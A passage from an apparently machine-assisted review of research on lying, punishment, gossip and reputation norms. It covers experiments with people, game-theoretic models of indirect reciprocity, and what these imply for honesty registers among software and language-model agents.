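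After receiving nothing, 81% would lie, compared with 17% after receiving everything. Among students who could pick the same payoffs directly, without saying anything false, the figures were 94% and 28%. So some people who were willing to take the money weren't willing to lie for it, and a larger share of them were unwilling to lie to a generous partner than to a mean one.

Much of this lying wasn't punishment. When a random draw decided the first payment, 70% still lied after receiving nothing, which was not significantly different from the 81% who lied when the partner had decided. A second version of the game isolates revenge better, because a successful lie left the liar with 9 tokens instead of 10. When the partner had chosen to send nothing, 56% lied anyway, against 15% when a random draw was responsible. The 56% was about the same as the share of others who chose the same outcome directly,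 so people were no longer reluctant to lie. Apparently people find it easier to justify a lie as punishment when telling it leaves them with less.

These players were retaliating for meanness. *Deceiving Others After Being Deceived* (Johnson, 2013) describes a study of retaliation for lies by Tyler and colleagues (2006). Participants read about another student, then watched a video in which the student sometimes contradicted what they had read. In a ten-minute conversation afterwards, participants lied more to students who had told the most self-serving lies. Slight exaggerations had no such effect.

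In an undergraduate thesis, Johnson used mock job interviews to test whether being lied to makes people lie to others. One actor lied to the participant, who then had the chance to lie to a different actor. Being lied to did not produce significantly more lies. The analysis covered only 35 students, too few to rule out a moderate effect, but it offers some reassurance that lies told to punish a liar might not spread to other relationships.

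In all these experiments, the person who lied back was the liar's victim. Indirect reciprocity requires an onlooker to lie to someone who deceived a third person, and other onlookers to approve. None of the experiments tests either requirement, so the case for treating a lie to a liar as acceptable rests on how people judge refused favours.

### What punishing does to the punisher's name

People often prefer helping the victim to sanctioning the offender. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) compared third parties who punished an offender with third parties who compensated the victim. Across 24 studies with 21,296 participants, those who compensated had better reputations and were preferred as partners. The studies covered economic games, injustice at work and incidents participants had witnessed in their own lives. The preference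 for partners who compensate held even among people who would rather punish.

Dhaliwal and colleagues compared punishing with compensating the victim, so their result doesn't show that punishers look worse than people who do nothing. They also found that the choice reflects the chooser's character, since people who compensate score lower on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. This signal would be weaker with software agents, because their choice may reflect only how somebody configured them.

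In the running example, a helper who made good the victim's loss would lose 5 and the liar would keep its gain of 1, so compensation alone deters nobody. A third agent can instead correct the lie by giving the listener the true figure before the listener acts on the false one, which prevents both the victim's loss and the liar's gain. All four norms approve of this correction as long as the listener is in good standing.

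It also matters whether the punisher was the victim. *Why we don't always punish* reports that, when choosing partners, people do not favor victims who punish, especially compared with victims who refrain, and prefer punishers who are third parties. In a further experiment with 189 participants, lenient victims and punishing third parties came across as moral. This pattern suits indirect reciprocity fairly well, since it leaves punishment to people the liar didn't harm.

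#### Punishing those who fail to punish

Stern judging condemns agents that spare a wrongdoer. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, tested whether people do the same, with 254 participants in Newcastle and 262 in Sonipat, India. Two players each decided whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation gave each of them 72 points, while a player who exploited a cooperator got 88 and left the cooperator with 24. One or three third parties then decided whether to punish, and each point they spent took three from the target. In one version, the three third parties could then punish each other.

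In both countries, third parties punished players who exploited a cooperator more than they punished anyone else. In Britain, each third party punished less often and less severely when other third parties were present, but their combined punishment was still larger. When third parties could punish each other, they punished those who had left an exploiter unpunished and those who had punished a cooperator. Six punishment points are enough to cancel the exploiter's gain of 16, and in Britain the expected punishment made mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

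Punishment was weaker overall in India. Third parties there punished peers who had spared an exploiter, but they did not reliably punish those who had punished a cooperator, and exploiting remained the better choice. Kamei and colleagues link the difference between the countries to how tight kinship ties have historically been in each, but do not claim to have proved it. Although two universities cannot represent two countries, the British results are the closest evidence in this literature of stern judging among people. They come from a game in which the punisher spends money and the facts are certain. By contrast, in Yamamoto's scenarios, where people could either refuse or do an ordinary favour, those who helped a bad recipient were rated well.

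#### Don't be a toad

In Colombia, people tell someone who interferes or informs on others *no sea sapo*, "don't be a toad". Fergusson, Guerra and Robinson (2024), in *Anti-Social Norms*, studied the phrase with university students there. One student divided a sum with a second, and a third could punish an unfair split. In one version, the first student could respond to punishment by sending the punisher the toad message, which didn't affect anyone's payoff. The mere possibility of receiving it reduced punishment, and the divisions became as unfair as if there had been no third party.

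About 80% of participants thought that third parties should punish unfairness, and the same share thought it inappropriate to send the message invoking the toad norm. Yet 55% of recipients of the split expected senders to use it if punished, and nearly a third of the punished senders eventually did. Fergusson and colleagues call a norm anti-social if most people reject it but expect most others to follow it. They trace the toad norm's strength in Colombia to the civil war of the 1950s, when informing could be deadly, and found that the message had a larger effect on students whose families had lived through that violence.

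The finding matters most for warnings, the sanction that every norm in the last section approved of, because the toad norm forbids warning others about a liar. A register that relies on agents to report lies may get fewer reports than its users say they want, if those users can tell their agents to mind their own business and expect everyone else to do so.

### Which lies count?

Whoever runs an honesty register must also decide what to record. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska presented nine lies from business negotiations to 832 German students and to 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States. Participants said whether each lie was immoral and whether the deceived party should be able to cancel the contract.

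Participants' answers depended heavily on what the lie was about. Among the German students, 85% condemned a seller's lie about how well a machine performs, and 86% would let the buyer cancel. Among the Italians, 82% considered it immoral to claim falsely that safety law rules out a feature, as did 79% of the Americans. But only 7% in each of these two countries considered it immoral for a buyer to lie about the highest price he would pay, and few in any sample would cancel a contract over it. Only 19 of the 1,717 participants condemned all nine lies.

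Between these extremes are lies that many people call wrong without wanting a remedy. In every sample, these included a seller's false claims that little stock was left or that another buyer was waiting. The gap between condemning a lie and wanting a remedy was widest in Germany, where the law gives the deceived party the broadest right to cancel.

A register that marked agents down for every false statement would punish bluffs about price that hardly anyone condemns, and users might resent losing a deal because their agent had bluffed as they would have done themselves. But if the register exempted those bluffs, listeners would learn to ignore every agent's statement about its limit. An agent can avoid the issue by declining to name a limit. The survey asked people to judge as outsiders, and they may judge differently when their own agent has just saved money by bluffing or lost money to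 a bluff.

### What users might accept

Theory conflicts most clearly with these verdicts over honest dealings with known liars. Stern judging gives an agent a bad name for them, as does the norm derived in the previous section for profitable deals. Yamamoto's participants, by contrast, gave people who helped a bad recipient a median of 11 or 12 out of 15. An operator who wants a boycott would have to explain why an agent lost its standing merely for trading honestly. The explanation might be easier because the act is a profitable deal rather than a favour. In Newcastle, third parties did punish peers who spared an exploiter, so people are not always lenient about this, but nobody in these experiments judged a trader who kept doing business with a cheat.

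Refusing to deal with a liar should meet much less resistance. People don't admire the refusal, but they don't hold it against the refuser either, and a register can do the same by leaving the refuser's reputation unchanged. For profitable deals, though, the register would still need to penalize trading with liars, and users are likely to question that penalty.

The survey and the die-roll experiment both point toward penalties that grow with the harm done, which would require a graded score instead of just the labels good and bad. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues found that scores with several levels can also make cooperation more robust, though their scores moved by one point whatever the offence.

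It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI agents. Most participants were students or online volunteers from a few countries, and they judged people, not agents. They were also told exactly what each player had done, such as refusing five times out of five, so they had no need to ask whether the record was right. Many answered for hypothetical cases or could punish for free, whereas a user whose agent walks away from a good deal loses money. Limited working memory may have kept Milinski's players from using standing, but software can look up the listener's record every time.

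Before choosing a norm, an operator could ask its users whether they approve of agents that refuse or report liars. The Colombian result suggests also asking whether they expect other users' agents to do the same.

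## What happens when agents disagree about who is a liar?

A listener's record can settle whether it is a liar only if all agents see the same record. Most of the theory so far has assumed that they do. Under this assumption, called public assessment, all agents share one opinion of each agent. Under private assessment, each agent forms its own opinions from the acts it happens to see, so two careful agents that follow the same norm can reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

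Suppose A misreads a message from C and concludes that C lied. A sanctions C, as the norm requires. D has a good opinion of C, so it considers the sanction unjustified and gives A a bad reputation. Later D sanctions A, and E, who still has a good opinion of A, gives D a bad reputation. One misreading has damaged three reputations, although nobody broke the norm.

### When every agent judges alone

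In the extreme case, opinions are statistically independent, so A's opinion of C says nothing about D's. This happens if only one onlooker sees each act. Let g be the chance that one agent has a good opinion of another, and suppose that everyone follows stern judging. An onlooker approves of a speaker when the two agree about the listener. Either both think it honest and the speaker tells it the truth, or both think it a liar and the speaker sanctions it. If they disagree, whatever the speaker does looks wrong to the onlooker. Before errors, then,

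g = g² + (1 − g)².

This equation has two solutions, g = 1 and g = ½. The first is unstable because the share of bad opinions doubles every turn when g is near 1. With both errors at 1%, g settles at exactly ½. If everyone starts with a good reputation, g falls to 64% after five turns and 50% after seven, whereas under image scoring it took about 50 turns to fall that far.

If half of the onlookers approve of truths and the other half approve of lies, a habitual liar has as good a reputation as anyone else, so reputations carry no information.

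*Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) gives equations for five norms and proves that reputations settle at the same values wherever they start. The table applies those equations to the running example, with a population of discriminators. The last three columns show payoffs per pair of turns when opinions are independent.

| Norm | In good standing, shared opinions | In good standing, independent opinions | Discriminator | Honest with everyone | Lone liar |
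|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 98% | 88% | 3.47 | 3.87 | 0.65 |
| Stern judging | 98% | 50% | 1.98 | 1.49 | 2.48 |
| Staying | 98% | 34% | 1.33 | 3.86 | 0.05 |
| Image scoring | 34% | 34% | 1.33 | 3.86 | 0.05 |
| Shunning | 34% | 1% | 0.04 | −0.89 | 0.05 |

Disagreement doesn't affect image scoring, since onlookers using it ignore the listener's reputation. Staying, which did best of the leading eight when reputations were public, drops to the level of image scoring. Simple standing holds up best because an onlooker with a bad opinion of the listener approves of whatever the speaker does.

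Even so, simple standing is much more sensitive to errors when agents don't share opinions. If both error rates fall from 1% to 0.1%, the share in bad standing falls only from 12% to 4%. With shared opinions, it would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

### Why independent opinions defeat every norm

In each row of the table, the highest payoff goes to an agent that treats everyone alike, by always telling the truth or always lying. Murase and Hilbe (2024) proved in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* that this holds in general.

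In their argument, Alice is about to speak to Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie may be her next partner, so his opinion of Bob matters for her future. If opinions are independent, she can't infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own, so she has no reason to act on hers. To Charlie, she seems to tell the truth at random with some fixed probability. Her payoff is therefore linear in the share of listeners she is honest with, so it is highest at one of the extremes. She should be honest with everyone if the expected reward exceeds what she gives up by being honest, and with nobody otherwise.

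A discriminator can do as well as anyone only when the two are exactly equal. This happens under generous scoring, where nothing stops other strategies from drifting in. All the norms have a milder form of this problem. With simple standing in the running example, an agent that tells the truth to a random 88% of its listeners, regardless of their records, earns exactly what a discriminator earns, and onlookers can't tell the two agents apart.

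The proof covers populations in which everyone starts with the same norm, so it does not rule out stable mixtures. Earlier work suggested that followers of simple standing and agents honest with everyone can coexist and keep liars out. Murase and Hilbe say it is unknown whether such a mixture would survive a wider range of strategies. The running example gives some reason to doubt that it would, because agents honest with everyone spread until discriminators are down to about 21%, and a lone liar then earns as much as anyone else.

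### How much agreement do sanctions need?

Real agents' opinions will seldom be fully independent, since some agents will see the same acts or talk to each other. Under Murase and Hilbe's conditions for partly correlated opinions, whether an agent benefits from sanctioning a listener it distrusts depends on h, the chance that an onlooker has a good opinion of that listener. Under simple standing, a sanction saves the agent 0.99 but forfeits 4.80 with probability h, so sanctioning is worthwhile only if h is below about 21%, or roughly c/b. Under stern judging, onlookers who share the bad opinion would also penalise honesty toward the listener, so sanctioning is worthwhile as long as h is below about 60%. For the same reason, stern judging gives an agent a motive to be honest with a listener it trusts only if at least 60% of onlookers trust that listener too.

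Stern judging therefore tolerates more disagreement, but it also produces far more. In the model from *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022), every agent watched every act, so opinions differed only because each agent made its own mistakes. Under stern judging, about half of the population still ended up thinking well of any given agent, however small the error rates. Onlookers approve of a speaker who tells the truth if they approved of the listener, and of a speaker who lies if they didn't. Each act therefore carries the split in opinion about the listener over to the speaker, and new errors bring that split closer to even.

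Under simple standing, both camps approve of a truthful statement, so it ends the disagreement. By Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas, at a 1% error rate, about 96% of agents are seen as good by 99% of onlookers, while about 2% are seen as good by only 2% of onlookers. Some agents in this second group made a mistake when they spoke, and the others sanctioned an agent that nearly everyone else trusted.

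Because of that last group, simple standing is still not safe. When liars are rare, a bad opinion is often the holder's misreading. With assessment errors only, Murase and Hilbe find that half of the other agents disagree with any given bad opinion, so discriminating is stable only if b/c lies between about 1 and 2. They note that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki had reached the same limits. With the running example's execution errors added, only about a third disagree and the upper limit rises to about 3, but the example's b/c of 5 is still above it. The more an honest partner is worth, the more an agent risks by sanctioning someone whom others may trust. The resulting advantage for lenient agents is only about 0.02 per pair of turns, about as large as their disadvantage when reputations are public.

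*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) had already shown by simulation that the leading eight mostly fail under such conditions. Players missed some acts, misread others, and could switch to always helping or never helping. Schmid and colleagues used that model as the baseline for their work on graded scores. Only L2, consistent standing, became common in it, while simple standing and stern judging hardly evolved.

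### Gossip and shared ledgers

Agents can bring their opinions into line by talking. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, worked out how much talk is enough. After each round of private observation, agents gossip in one of two ways. In the first, every agent repeatedly adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen peer about each of the others. In the second, each agent consults a single source with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own view. The two turn out to be mathematically equivalent. If T is the number of rounds of peer gossip and N the size of the population, then

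T/N = −log(1 − Q²).

Q² appears because agreement is guaranteed only when both speaker and onlooker have consulted the source.

For stern judging, they derived the minimum T/N at which a population of discriminators resists both liars and lenient agents. In the running example, this is 0.11, or 11 rounds among 100 agents. This is equivalent to each agent consulting a shared source about a third of the time.

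A stable population can still be a bad one, even if the requirement for stability sounds modest. The table shows the results of their equations at different levels of consultation.

| Chance of consulting the shared source | Equivalent rounds of gossip among 100 agents | In good standing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% | 1.98 |
| 33% | 12 | 56% | 2.22 |
| 50% | 29 | 65% | 2.59 |
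| 70% | 67 | 87% | 3.44 |
| 80% | 102 | 94% | 3.74 |
| 90% | 166 | 97% | 3.84 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 98% | 3.88 |

At the minimum, nearly half of all opinions are still bad. The big gains come when Q is around 70%, because near full agreement each mistaken bad opinion leads to 2(1 − Q²) new ones in the next turn. Mistakes therefore multiply when Q is below about 71% (Q² < 1/2) and die out above that.

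For software agents, the obvious single source is a ledger that every agent checks every time. Its main advantage is that agents agree even when it is wrong. Under stern judging, a shared ledger keeps 83% of agents in good standing when both error rates are 10%. When agents keep separate records, only 50% are in good standing, even if they err just 1% of the time.

The drawback is that agents must follow the ledger even when their own evidence contradicts it. An agent that caught C lying must still treat C as honest if the ledger lists C in good standing. It has a selfish reason to comply, since onlookers will judge it by the ledger, but its user may be unhappy with that. An error in the ledger also affects C's dealings with everyone.

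Agents can disagree again when there is more than one ledger. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) studied populations split into gossip groups that agree internally but not with one another. In its model, with b = 2, c = 1 and 2% errors, simple standing kept liars out for any number of groups, while stern judging and shunning could lose cooperation as the number grew. Stern judging kept working with more groups when agents dealt mostly within their own group. In the running example, if every agent consults one of several equally popular ledgers and each ledger judges from its own observations, stern judging leaves 88% in good standing with two ledgers, 72% with three and 55% with ten. Marketplaces that want to use stern judging would benefit from merging their records first.

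Garbled messages make gossip less effective. Kawakatsu and colleagues let each retelling reverse an opinion with a small probability, and found that agents had to gossip for longer to sustain cooperation. The ratio b/c also had to be higher, even with unlimited gossip. A bias toward turning bad reports into good ones reduced the amount of gossip needed, and a slight bias in the other direction increased it. When retelling was very unreliable, a strong bias either way helped because it made everyone agree. These results apply to errors that occur at constant rates, and agents that lie strategically about one another are a harder problem.

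### Softer judgments

Another approach is to make each disagreement matter less, as Schmid and colleagues do by scoring reputations from −5 to +5. This doesn't rescue every norm. Only L1, L2, L7 (staying) and L8 succeeded. Under L1, L2 and L7, cooperation stayed above 80% even when players misread one act in ten. Simple standing and stern judging still failed because both approve when an agent in bad standing lies to another agent in bad standing. Schmid and colleagues conclude that under private information a norm must never approve of that act.

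Scores also speed up recovery. After a single disagreement, the time needed to restore agreement grew in proportion to population size with scores, but could grow faster with good and bad labels.

Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, found that people's judgments followed a simpler scale. Each participant rated a donor in one of 18 scenarios, which varied what the donor did and whether donor and recipient had a good, a bad or no known reputation. On a scale of bad, neutral and good, helping raised the donor one level and refusing lowered the donor one level, except that refusing a bad recipient changed nothing. When they simulated this rule with b = 3 and c = 1, players who helped anyone neutral or good eventually took over the population, and nearly everyone cooperated.

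Their model assumes shared reputations, so it doesn't test how the rule handles disagreement. A calculation in the running example suggests it would do well. When opinions are fully independent and agents are honest with anyone neutral or better, over 99.9% stay at neutral or better, because a good agent now has to offend an onlooker twice before that onlooker considers it a liar. The drawback is that a first lie goes almost unpunished. An agent that lies at random about once in 14 statements earns 3.99 per pair of turns, compared with 3.96 for one that never means to lie.

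Onlookers can also avoid the problem by not judging sanctions at all. The plain honesty score records only statements, so an agent that refuses to deal with a supposed liar keeps its reputation whatever onlookers think of the target. Under this score, 98% of agents stay in good standing whether opinions are shared or not. But it still lets agents refuse everyone when honesty is a favour, and it still gives them no reason to turn down a profitable deal with a liar. Penalising such deals makes disagreement affect reputations again, since an agent may trust a partner whom an onlooker considers a liar. With independent opinions, and if unexplained refusals don't affect reputation, that penalty lowers the share in good standing to about 78%.

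### Learning agents that gossip

*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) tested how far reputations should spread among agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent formed opinions from what it saw, then averaged them with those of all agents within a set distance. The experiments ranged from no sharing, through local sharing, to sharing with everyone.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma for 15 agents, regrouped at random into tables of five before each of 1,000 rounds. An agent's opinion of a tablemate rose if the tablemate cooperated and fell if it exploited the agent's own cooperation. The agents learned to defect every time without reputation, but with it they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whatever the broadcast range. Wu and Silva suggest that the range made little difference because each agent met four others per round and soon knew most of the population first-hand.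 Learning converged most slowly, and results varied most between runs, when agents broadcast to everyone.

In the second game, Harvest, ten agents collected apples, which stopped regrowing in a patch once agents had picked it bare. Agents could also fire a beam that briefly removed another agent from play. The norm condemned taking the last apples in a patch and firing at agents in good standing, but it did not condemn firing at agents in bad standing. In that respect it resembled simple standing.

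| Broadcast range | Apples and sustainability | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | About 50 apples per agent, after a peak of 67; patches exhausted early | Least peaceful, least accurate punishment |
| Reputation, no sharing | Over 110 apples; sustainability varies widely between runs | About as equal as without reputation |
| Local | More apples and better sustainability than without sharing | Keeps equality and peacefulness high |
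| Everyone | Most apples, best sustainability | Most accurate punishment, but lower equality and slightly less peace |

Wu and Silva suggest the inequality may arise because, when everyone knows which agent has a bad reputation, everyone targets that agent and it struggles to recover. Local sharing avoided most of the inequality while keeping most of the gains.

These results are weaker evidence about disagreement than they might seem. Every agent's reward included a bonus for its own reputation, which the program computed by averaging the whole population's opinions, even in the runs where agents shared nothing. The program used the same average to decide whether a target deserved the beam. So agents could disagree about whom to punish, but they all judged a given punishment by the same record. Wu and Silva also assumed that agents report their opinions truthfully.

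## What happens when the reports about liars are false?

Wu and Silva assumed that agents pass on their opinions truthfully. But an agent that says "C lied to me" may itself be lying. Gossip and shared ledgers help agents agree about who is a liar, but they spread false accusations as fast as true ones.

### Why honest gossip dies out

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) tests what happens when some players lie in their gossip. It starts from the model Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak used to compare refusal with costly punishment. Each of 100 players keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. Between rounds of the donation game, one player asks another about a third and adopts the answer. In the original model, the answers were honest apart from occasional mistakes.

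Számadó and colleagues gave each player one of four ways to report on others. Honest players reported what they believed. The others called everyone good, called everyone bad, or reported the opposite of what they believed. At the start, 80% of players were honest and 80% followed a cooperative action rule, with the rest assigned at random. The cooperative rule was to help the good and refuse the bad under simple standing and stern judging. Under image scoring and shunning, it was to help the good and pay 1 to take 4 from the bad. Reporting strategies and action rules could then evolve.

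Helping cost 1, and its benefit took 17 values between 1 and 5. Each norm had 100 runs at each value, or 1,700 in total. A run counted as a collapse once the original action rule had vanished and players helped less than 5% of the time. Of two further sets of runs, one started with 90% honest and cooperative players, and the other made punishment harsher by taking 6 from its target. The table shows how many of the 1,700 runs sustained cooperation for 10,000 generations.

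| Norm | 80% honest at the start | 90% honest at the start | 80% honest, harsher punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0 | 0 | No punishment used |
| Image scoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shunning | 89 | 105 | 120 |
| Simple standing | 96 | 107 | No punishment used |

Even the best norm failed in about 94% of runs. The remaining runs were weak successes, since players only had to keep helping slightly more than 5% of the time. Some failures were inevitable, because at a benefit of 1 no norm can make helping worthwhile. Stern judging failed every time, as one might expect, since under it each disagreement leads to more. Simple standing did as badly at low benefits, but at high benefits it lasted at least as long as shunning.

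The collapse happens because nothing in the model rewards an honest answer. A player loses nothing by answering and gets nothing back from the player who asked. So the share of honest reporters drifts at random, and the four ways of answering end up about as common as chance would make them. Honest answering could take over only if the other three ways happened to die out early, while they were still rare.

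Let h be the share of honest reporters and r the share who report the opposite of what they believe. A good agent gets a good report with probability h plus the share who praise everyone. A bad agent gets one with probability r plus that same share. The difference, h − r, measures how well a report distinguishes good agents from bad ones, and it replaces q in the condition q > c/b. If the dishonest 20% divide evenly among their three strategies, h − r starts at 0.73, well above the 0.2 required in the running example. Each retelling multiplies it by 0.73 again, so after six retellings it is below 0.2. When all four strategies are equally common, h − r is zero and gossip carries no information.

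*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) reviewed simulations with conflicting results and attributed the conflict to how each one modelled false information. Reputation systems can withstand a fixed rate of error, but they are vulnerable when lying is a strategy that can spread through the population.

### Making reporters answer for what they report

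In the 2016 model, players' reputations depend only on how they treat recipients, so they can slander anyone without consequence. Under a norm of truthfulness, a false report counts as a lie like any other and can damage the reporter's own reputation.

In the running example, a reporter who lies expects to lose 4.80 times d, the probability that onlookers discover the falsehood and know whom to blame. A reporter with no stake gains nothing by lying, so it does better by being honest whenever d is above zero. By the rule of thumb used earlier for leniency, a d of about 1% is enough to outweigh chance in a population of 100. A reporter that stands to gain 1 from a false report will lie unless d exceeds about 21%, the same threshold as for any other lie.

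The victim of a lie often finds out about it, even though the public seldom can. As long as victims gain nothing by inventing complaints, occasional checks keep their complaints honest, and gossip can then inform the whole population of these lies.

For this to work, onlookers must be able to trace a report to its author, compare it with the facts and mark the author down if it is false. Gossips can avoid being traced by saying they heard the story from somebody else. According to *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, attributing a story to "someone" removes the chance to punish the teller, and people in a vignette study across several languages were more likely to present information as indirect when it was false. A register could treat every accusation as its sender's own claim, whatever source the sender mentions.

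Judging reporters also discourages honest ones. If onlookers judge a report like any other statement, an honest reporter in good standing gets a bad reputation about 2% of the time because someone makes a mistake. The reporter loses an average of 0.1 per report and would lose nothing by staying silent. Számadó and colleagues point to a model by Suzuki and Kimura in which any cost of building reputations, however small, prevented a reputation system from evolving.

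One remedy is to change a reporter's reputation only when a check proves its report false. If checks cover one report in a hundred, an honest reporter with a 1% error rate loses 0.0005 per report on average, while a reporter that always lies loses 0.05. Honest reporters would still need a small reward to make up for the effort of reporting.

### Who checks the checkers?

Számadó and colleagues doubted that checking reports could make gossip reliable, because of what they call the problem of "second order honesty". Others have to believe the observer who exposes a false report, and that observer may be lying too. Adding another layer of observers doesn't solve the problem, because they may also lie.

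When the reports are about lies, though, a single fact may settle every layer. Suppose A reports that L lied about a delivery date, B reports that A's accusation is false, and C reports that B is covering for L. However long this chain grows, every report in it depends on whether L's date was right. Once the goods arrive or fail to, every agent that reported falsely can lose its good reputation. So the regress ends if somebody recorded what L said and the truth eventually comes out, whereas an unrecorded refusal to help can't be checked this way.

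If the truth never comes out, onlookers can only compare reports with one another. Honest reporting can still sustain itself, because honest witnesses contradict a lone liar, who then loses its good reputation. False reporting can sustain itself in the same way. If most agents cover for a dishonest seller, an agent that tells the truth about the seller will look like the liar. More witnesses help only if most of them are honest. If one agent in five colludes, colluders will be the majority of three randomly chosen witnesses about 10% of the time, and of nine witnesses about 2% of the time.

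In most exchanges between agents, the only witnesses are the two agents involved. If the register accepts every accusation, any agent can ruin any other's reputation. If it rejects every accusation, complaints achieve nothing. Lowering both agents' reputations deters false accusations, since the accuser loses as much as its target, but it also means an honest victim damages its own reputation by complaining.

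When reputations can only be good or bad, an agent that already has a bad one loses nothing by making false accusations. Ignoring complaints from such agents would guard against this, but it would give a liar a reason to accuse its victim first, because a successful accusation would also discredit the victim's later reports. A register could remove that incentive by weighing each complaint according to the accuser's standing before the disputed exchange, no matter when the complaint arrives.

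### Reporters with something at stake

So far the reporter has mostly been a bystander. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, asked when honest gossip pays for someone whose own fortunes depend on the hearer and on the target, meaning the person the gossip is about. Let Vᵣ be the reporter's stake in the hearer and Vₜ its stake in the target. A stake is positive for an ally, negative for a rival and zero for a stranger. The reporter should be honest when

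Vᵣ × (the hearer's gain from an honest report) + Vₜ × (the target's gain from an honest report) > 0,

where each gain compares an honest report with a false one and may be negative. If an honest report helps the reporter's allies and hurts its rivals, the reporter should always be honest. If it does the opposite, the reporter should always lie. In mixed cases the sizes matter.

Applied to the donation game, the rule gives an awkward result. An honest report about a cooperative target makes the hearer pay c and gives the target b, so honesty pays if bVₜ > cVᵣ. About an uncooperative target, honesty pays if cVᵣ > bVₜ. No pair of stakes satisfies both conditions, so a reporter that cares only about the hearer would call everyone a cheat to save the hearer the donation. (The analysis covers a single game and leaves out the hearer's own reputation.)

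Business deals are more promising. In the example from the section on punishment, the listener gains 3 and the speaker gains 1 from an honest deal, while the listener loses 2 and the speaker gains 2 from a dishonest one. Suppose the hearer of the gossip is about to be the listener in a deal with the target. The reporter gains from praising an honest target if 3Vᵣ + Vₜ > 0, and from warning about a liar if Vᵣ > Vₜ. A reporter with some stake in the hearer and little in the target meets both conditions. A reporter close to the target will cover up its lies, and a bitter enough rival will slander it even when it is honest.

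Agents that belong to one company share its profits, so they have good reason to warn one another truthfully and just as much reason to vouch falsely for one another to outsiders. A register that counts endorsements would therefore have to record which agents have the same owner.

Wu and colleagues assume that hearers believe everything, so liars in their model face no penalty for getting caught. Evidence on people broadly fits their predictions. In an experiment by Peters and Fonseca that Giardini and colleagues describe, lies were twice as common when gossipers competed, although this had no discernible effect on trust. Giardini and colleagues also note that in most experiments where gossip promotes cooperation, participants had no reason to lie. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* adds that most such experiments compared gossip with having no reputations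 at all, so the benefit may come from reputation rather than gossip.

#### Cross-checking and social bonds

Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, gave 234 students in Budapest a reason to slander one another. The students played prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. After five rounds they could also send happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and they rated everyone's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Students' earnings depended on their average rating relative to five rivals, strongly in half of the sessions and weakly in the rest. Gossip about rivals was more negative.

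The experiment tested two safeguards. In some sessions, a student could ask for a second opinion about the same person. In others, the hearer could reply to the sender with gossip, as a simple form of social bonding. Neither raised cooperation, which averaged 30.9% with second opinions, 40.3% with replies and 41.8% with no safeguard. Second opinions stopped the slander of rivals when little money depended on the ratings, but not when a lot did. They often contradicted the first opinion, and students in those sessions gave lower ratings in general.

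Some of the students' habits would help a register work. They gave no weight to negative messages from people they distrusted, and they took about 4 points off their ratings of players who could have gossiped but stayed silent. In every condition, players who had cooperated more in the past received more cooperation. Yet cooperation fell from 52% when gossip began to 30% in the last round, so fairly reliable reputations were not enough to sustain it. Each safeguard was tested in only four sessions, and a face conveys far less than a written complaint with evidence.

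In theory, first-hand experience works better. Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), as summarised by Számadó and colleagues, modelled defectors who spread good rumours about themselves. Strategies similar to tit-for-tat could resist these liars if players met often enough to compare the rumours with what they saw, but the liars spread if meetings were few. Players who passed on a good rumour only when their own experience confirmed it could also resist. Agents that deal once with each of many strangers can seldom check rumours against their own experience.

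### Lying to seem honest

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models a population that talks only about who is honest. Agents talk in pairs about the honesty of a third agent or of one of the two. Each agent wants others to think it honest, but tells the truth a fixed share of the time. It stores its opinion of every agent as a probability distribution, roughly a count of apparently honest and dishonest statements. It also keeps lists of friends, who speak well of it, and enemies, who don't. When it lies, it praises its friends and criticizes its enemies.

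Listeners detect lies mainly by comparing a statement with what they already believe, so a good liar says something only slightly different. Comparing statements this way also makes listeners more suspicious of honest agents whose news is surprising. Listeners give more weight to statements from agents with a reputation for honesty, so a good reputation helps a liar. The only other clue is that most agents "blush" in 10% of their lies. In the running example, that clue is too weak to deter lying, because a lie with a 90% chance of passing is still worth telling.

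The simulations produced collective effects including echo chambers, self-deception and group opinions that stopped changing, though Enßlin and colleagues caution that some effects may come from arbitrary modelling choices. Because the agents' honesty is fixed, the simulations can't show whether liars would learn to reform. They do show that when nobody can check the facts, an honesty norm can lead agents to reward others for agreeing with them.

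### Public gossip among language models

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (ICML, 2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested gossip among language models with a system called ALIGN. After each donation game, the recipient posts any message it likes about the donor to a permanent public log, which all agents can read before they act.

#### The equilibrium results

The paper first works out when self-interested agents could cooperate if no two ever meet twice. The standard is subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy at any point, whatever has happened before. If everyone knows which round is the last, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse, even when all acts are public. Refusing in the last round has no consequences, so agents refuse then, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the game has no known end but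 only the two players see each act, everyone still refuses. If the game has no known end and all acts are public, helping can be an equilibrium when the discount factor γ is at least c/b, essentially the condition that Geng and colleagues found for learning agents. The condition is the same when recipients gossip publicly.

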